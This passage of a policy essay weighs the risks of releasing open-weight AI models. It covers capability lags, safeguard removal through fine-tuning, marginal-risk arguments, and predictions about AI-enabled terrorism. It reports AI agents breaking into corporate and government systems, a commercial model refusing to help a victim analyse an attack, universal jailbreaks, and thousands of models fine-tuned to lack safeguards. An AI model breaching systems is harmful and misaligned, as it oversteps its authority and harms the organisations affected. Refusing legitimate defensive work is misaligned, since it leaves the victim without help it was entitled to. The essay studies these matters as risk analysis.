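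If open models reach the same level some months later, their developers cannot rely on those safeguards or on older reassurances. Meta's trial of Llama 3 dates from 2024, and OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss from the summer of 2025. Each may have been right about its own model without being evidence about one released in 2026. On this argument, developers should therefore provide new evidence about each substantially stronger model, though that evidence could turn out to be reassuring.

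AISI measured its lag of four to seven months only on cyber tasks, so it is weak evidence about biology. Progress in the two subjects could differ a great deal, because developers can automate training and testing more easily for hacking than for biology, and some also remove hazardous biological material from their training data.

But the two lags don't have to be equal for the argument to hold. GLM-5.2 came out almost 13 months after Claude Opus 4. Any lag in biology shorter than that would put GLM-5.2 at or above the level at which Anthropic first thought extra protection necessary. The conclusion would fail only if the biology lag were about twice CAISI's six-month estimate for overall ability.

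CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 show how much the gap can vary between subjects.

| Test, with scores in per cent | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building exploits for known browser flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Difficult hacking-contest problems | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Olympiad-style science problems | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

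GLM-5.2 was far behind the newest closed models in hacking, but the differences in science were mostly small enough to be due to chance. Open models may lag less in scientific knowledge than in hacking, which would strengthen the argument. Or the science tests may have become too easy to show differences between the models, particularly the graduate-level questions, on which every model scored above 90%. The questions also cover physics and chemistry, and none of them measures help with weapons.

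SaferAI's assessment is more direct evidence, since it found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind on biological tasks as well. Beam also outscored human experts on tests of biological knowledge. These results make a lag of more than a year in biological knowledge unlikely, but an attacker needs more than knowledge.

A developer can instead dispute the first premise. Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards because their models might enable an attack, but neither had shown that its model would. An open model that catches up with a closed one therefore poses the same possible danger, not a proven one. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, leading models without safety classifiers did not visibly help novices finish the central tasks. Those models were from roughly the generation that prompted the stronger safeguards, so the trial is the best available evidence that the safeguards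 were not yet needed for novices working in a laboratory.

However, that trial was too small to rule out a doubling of success, and closed models have improved since. GLM-5.2 matched the overall ability of a closed model released in December 2025, after the trial ended. Developers of open models can cite the trial as a reason to doubt that models as capable as those of mid-2025 are dangerous, but they need new results for more capable models.

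Outsiders have so far produced few such results. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's willingness to answer biological questions but not its ability to help with a biological weapon, and AISI's study of the lag covered only hacking. The GLM-5.3 assessments by CAISI, Anthropic, Irregular and the Japanese institute also concentrated on cyber abilities. The evidence is therefore thinnest on biological weapons, the harm for which closed developers first said their safeguards were essential.

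Citing the short lag, a column in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to concentrate on securing computer systems instead. AISI also treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Focusing on defence is sensible for hacking, because a company can install a software update within days of learning about a flaw. Biological defences such as vaccines take much longer to develop and distribute, so a warning of four to seven months would help far less.

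## Modified copies and the effect of many releases together

The outside tests of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 covered the weights that Z.ai published. Many people run modified copies instead, because anyone can alter a downloaded model and publish the result, and each new release gives them more to work with. An assurance about one model on one date is therefore weak evidence about the risk from later modified copies, or about the risk that many releases add together.

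### What people do with released weights

Most changes are made without harmful intent. A company might fine-tune a model on its own documents to answer customers' questions better. But even training on benign data can weaken a model's refusals, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The developer's tests of those refusals then no longer apply to the modified copy.

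Other people merge models by combining the weights of two or more closely related ones. A merged model may have a skill from one original model and the weak safeguards of another, so tests of the originals don't show how it will behave.

Tools change what a model can do without altering its weights. OpenAI attributed much of gpt-oss's improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding a browser. Tools also limit the benefit of leaving hazardous material out of training, because the model may still be able to use such material if a search tool supplies it.

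The hardest change to anticipate is training on a newer model's outputs. Developers often improve a weaker model by training it on a stronger one's answers, and an old open model might gain abilities this way that no model had when its developer tested it. OpenAI's researchers could not have trained gpt-oss on the outputs of models that appeared in 2026, and METR noted that OpenAI's threat model did not cover major retraining by others.

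An attacker does not need to be able to modify a model. The framework distinguishes four kinds of user, from ordinary people who modify nothing to groups with resources comparable to a developer's own team. If a professional team removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result, ordinary users can download it, however difficult it was to make.

The risk from modified copies depends on how many people modify a model as well as how skilled they are. Suppose 200 capable groups work on a model over several years, and each has a 2% chance of producing a version more dangerous than the developer's tests suggested was possible. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one group produces such a version is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%.

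In practice, the groups' chances of success are correlated. If a model is too small for a task, all 200 groups may fail for the same reason, and a single good team can discover that limit before release. OpenAI's failure to improve gpt-oss much at hacking may be an example. The calculation is more worrying when success depends on an unusual idea or a rare dataset, because one team's failure is then only weak evidence that the other 199 would fail.

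### How many copies there are

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who studies the risks of open-weight models, reported in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025) that Hugging Face hosted about 7,000 models explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) gives the number of text-generation models on the site as more than 200,000. That total includes original models, but most are probably derivatives because few organisations can train a large model from scratch.

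The figure of 7,000 could be too low or too high as a measure of the problem. It leaves out copies that people keep private or publish elsewhere, and may miss any whose makers do not advertise the missing safeguards. But some entries may be near-duplicates, and many may be small or outdated models of little use to an attacker, thousands of which would matter less than one well-made copy of a very capable model.

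The count shows that people routinely remove safeguards and share the results, so developers cannot treat this as a remote possibility. Better defences may make tampering harder. Casper estimates that carefully selecting training data makes models roughly ten times as resistant, but says that current techniques still withstand only a limited amount of hostile training.

### Judging a release by its most dangerous version

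Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote the November 2026 framework with Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models. They recommend assessing an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get it to do through fine-tuning. They also recommend a lower danger threshold for an open release than for a hosted service, because the developer of a hosted service can still monitor users and exclude some of them.

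A hypothetical example shows why it matters both to test a model after hostile fine-tuning and to lower the threshold for open releases. Suppose a developer scores dangerous ability out of 100 and accepts scores up to 60 for a hosted model. Its new model scores 45 as released and 55 after hostile fine-tuning, so it passes on either score. If the developer lowers the threshold to 50 for an open release, the model still passes on the first score but fails on the second.

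A developer could object that this counts the same danger twice, because the score of 55 already accounts for what attackers can do to the model. The objection has some merit if the only reason for the lower threshold is that people can modify the weights. But the framework also bases the lower threshold on the fact that an open release reaches every kind of user at once, and that nobody can watch for misuse or cut off an attacker. Fine-tuning scores do not measure either of these factors.

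The proposed threshold depends on four factors: the setting in which people use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society can withstand the harm. Under it, a release becomes unacceptable when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous to release one year might therefore be acceptable a few years later, once defences have improved.

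This is sensible in principle but hard to apply, because an open release reaches every country on the same day, including those with the weakest hospitals and the oldest software. The framework does not specify whose resilience should count. It also gives no figure for how much lower the threshold for open models should be, and recommends a holistic judgement instead. OpenAI defended its unpublished thresholds in similar terms, and METR's objection to them applies here too.

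The framework is more definite about what a developer should do once a model has been rated. The developer may release the weights in full only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for modified versions too, including those without safeguards. For models in a middle category, it should restrict access or release in stages. It should suspend the release of any model that crosses a red line for a particular danger, such as biological weapons.

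The authors cite Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. But they say that safety training is the only protection that still applies after the weights are released, so a delay cannot make up for safeguards as weak as GLM-5.3's proved to be.

### The case for comparing a model with its rivals

OpenAI and Reflection AI both relied partly on the fact that similar open models already existed. The argument is stronger than critics sometimes allow. An attacker who can choose among several models will use the best one for the job, so a new model helps only by the amount it exceeds that one:

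added ability = max(0, new model's ability − best existing model's ability)

If the new model is no more capable than existing open models, it gives attackers no added ability, however dangerous the existing models are. A developer can therefore accept the critics' worst fears about open models and still correctly conclude that releasing one more would not increase the danger. Withholding it would deprive researchers, small companies and people with private data of a useful tool, while attackers would keep using the models they already have. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* accepts this reasoning to a point, describing the added risk as minimal when a model only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible.

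If attackers can already get help from closed models, an open release adds less risk than a comparison with perfectly protected models would suggest. Juelich writes in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American federal government, reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them. According to The Next Web, the research group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's refusals on many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

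An attacker may lose access to a hosted model within a month, whereas a downloaded model keeps working. A fair comparison would have to consider how long each is likely to remain available, as well as how much it helps today.

The formula also treats ability as a single number. Two models may each solve half of a set of problems. If they solve the same half, the second adds nothing, but if their successes are unrelated, an attacker who has both and can recognise a correct answer could solve about three-quarters. Developers usually compare average scores, which would be 50% for both models in either case. To support a claim of no added ability, they would need to show how much the sets of solved problems overlap.

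Scores also don't show whether a model will reach more people than its rivals, a risk that Thinking Machines acknowledged for Inkling. The argument from existing models is strongest when a release closely resembles an earlier one in its strengths and cost as well as its average score.

### How small increases add up

A new model is usually a little better than the existing ones. Wallace and colleagues thought that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability, and Beam had the highest score, by a fraction of a point, on a test of knowledge about human pathogens. Suppose that ten developers release models one after another, each 5% more capable than the best model before it. Each developer compares its model with the latest rival and calls the difference insignificant, but the tenth model is about 63% more capable than the best model available before the first release.

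| Release | Increase over the previous best model | Increase over the starting point |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 5% |
| Second | 5% | 10% |
| Fifth | 5% | 28% |
| Tenth | 5% | 63% |

Ten successive 5% increases compound to 63%, not 50%, because each builds on the last (1.05^10 is about 1.63). All ten statements could be honest, and someone who read only those statements would still not learn that open models had become much more capable.

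Ordinary tests would probably miss each step. If the starting model answers 50% of questions correctly, the next one answers 52.5%. By the formula used earlier for trials with people, a test would need about 6,300 questions for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Giving both models the same questions reduces the number, but it would still be far more than the 108 in ProtocolQA. A test of 32 questions would be enough to detect the whole rise, from 50% to about 81%.

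*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warns that small increases in risk across successive releases can compound into a substantial increase, even when each release looks acceptable on its own. It proposes that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed the appropriate threshold.

Another part of the same framework may make the problem worse because it ties scrutiny to how a model compares with the best closed models, and recommends lighter measures for releases well below that level. As closed models improve, an open model of a given ability falls further behind them and qualifies for less scrutiny, although it is as useful to an attacker as before. The framework's red lines would still apply, so its protection against this decline in scrutiny depends on how strictly developers follow them.

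Marginal risk assessments can account for accumulation. If developers measured every increase accurately and somebody added them up, the sum would be the full 63%. The mistake is to round each increase down to zero and then measure the next one from the higher baseline. A fixed threshold prevents this because the tenth developer has to meet the same standard as the first. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its own "High" threshold as well as with other open models, so the criticism applies less to gpt-oss than to Beam, which Reflection AI rated by comparison with its rivals.

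Risk also does not rise in direct proportion to ability. A 63% higher score might lead to no additional attacks if something else, such as a lack of laboratory skill, still stops nearly everyone, or to many more if missing knowledge was the last obstacle. Defences may also improve in the meantime. If they became 3% stronger with each release, measured on a comparable scale, ten releases would widen the gap between attackers' tools and defences by about 21% instead of 63%.

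A developer can fairly reply that it cannot stop the accumulation alone. If the fourth company in the example withheld its model, the fifth would soon release one about 10% better than the best available, and the tenth would still reach the same level. Withholding one model would cause a short delay, or a longer one if later developers had been relying on its weights. The accumulation problem is therefore a better argument for a common standard than for blaming any single release.

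### Defensive use and public scrutiny

Open weights also help defenders, as Hugging Face found in July 2026 after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems and carried out tens of thousands of automated actions. Boudier recounts in *Be Ready Before the Attack* (2026) that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but this did not work. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. The headline of SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) attributes the switch to a refusal by a commercial model.

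Using a model to investigate an attack means giving it large amounts of real attack material, which can look much like a request for help with hacking. A safeguard that cannot tell the two apart will sometimes block the victim. GLM-5.2 was useful here for much the same reason it worried its critics, since it had refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks. Hugging Face has an interest in publicising the episode because its business depends on open models, but a closed model's safeguards did hinder a defender.

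Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated because he thinks attackers adapt faster than their targets. He says in The Next Web that a hospital can't adapt within a week the way a ransomware gang can change its tactics.

The two men may have different defenders in mind. Hugging Face employs specialists who can run a large model on the company's own machines during an emergency. Boudier advises other companies to set up such a model before an attack, which is realistic for a large firm but much less so for a small hospital. Delangue's argument works better for shared software, where one team can find a flaw and protect everyone who installs the fix. Papadatos's point then depends on how many organisations install the fix before attackers exploit the flaw, which one AI company's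 successful defence cannot show.

Defenders can also get help without open weights. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. This gave them a head start over attackers, which an immediate open release could not have done. But Anthropic chose who took part. Defenders can use open weights without a company's approval, including those who discover during an attack that the usual models won't help.

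Public scrutiny is another benefit, and much of the outside evidence about GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 depended on it. Researchers can test an open model with the same tools an attacker would use, and can study its internal workings as well as its answers. However, developers cannot recall a release, so this scrutiny helps them more with the next release than with the current one.

### What the record so far can show

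Defenders of openness can also point out that no open-weight model is known to have contributed to a catastrophe. The widely reported breaches of 2026 did not come from open-weight models. Pazzanese's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reports that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into hundreds of corporate and government systems. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that extremists will exploit AI opportunistically, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

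Misuse short of catastrophe is well established. Casper reports that offenders favour open models for making images of child sexual abuse because the models work offline with few opportunities for moderation, which is the feature that critics worry about. Former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, told Juelich that they began using AI years ago. Their accounts show that a violent group will adopt AI, but not that it needed open weights.

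Counts of downloads and modified copies cannot show whether cases like these could lead to a catastrophe. Researchers, hobbyists and companies also download models with weakened safeguards, and one person may download the same model many times. A sharp rise in downloads would show greater access, but not how many people intended harm or whether the model helped them.

The absence of a known catastrophe is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. About 2.4 years have passed since Meta released Llama 3.1. If open models caused one catastrophic attack every ten years on average, the chance of seeing none in that time would be e^(−0.24), or about 79%. At one attack every hundred years, it would be about 98%. The absence of an attack so far therefore does little to show which rate is closer to the truth, though the first would mean ten times as many attacks.

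Going 2.4 years without a catastrophe does count against more extreme forecasts. If catastrophes happened once a year on average, the chance of seeing none in that time would be only about 9%. But for most of that period, the models were weaker. The weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for only about three months by early December 2026, so there is very little experience with models that capable.

Investigators may also overlook an open model's role. When a hosted model is involved in an attack, its developer may have logs, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed breaches by their own agents. Nobody keeps such logs for a model running on a criminal's machine. Some of the difference in recorded incidents between closed and open models may therefore arise because a closed model's involvement is easier to detect.

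### Predictions that events could refute

Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and Juelich tried to make claims in the debate easier to check by making nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur. The predictions appear in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 15 October 2026. A pre-mortem is an exercise in which people imagine that something has gone wrong and work out what could have caused it.

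Casper told Pazzanese that a terrorist attack counts as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. These figures come from definitions in existing AI laws. Casper also said that the model involved in the first major attack would probably be either an open-weight one or a closed one with poor safeguards.

This is a real but lenient test, because the prediction covers two broad possibilities and people may be inclined after an attack to call any safeguards that failed poor ones. Investigators would need a standard for good safeguards set before the attack. The prediction also covers only how an attack will happen, not whether or when, so more years without one would neither support nor refute it.

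Even a correct prediction would not settle the question of marginal risk. If attackers used an open-weight model, investigators would still have to determine whether an older model, a hosted one or a search engine would have worked as well. But they could establish which kind of model was involved and whether the damage passed a stated figure. Reflection AI's assurance about Beam is harder to check because the company gave no damage figure.
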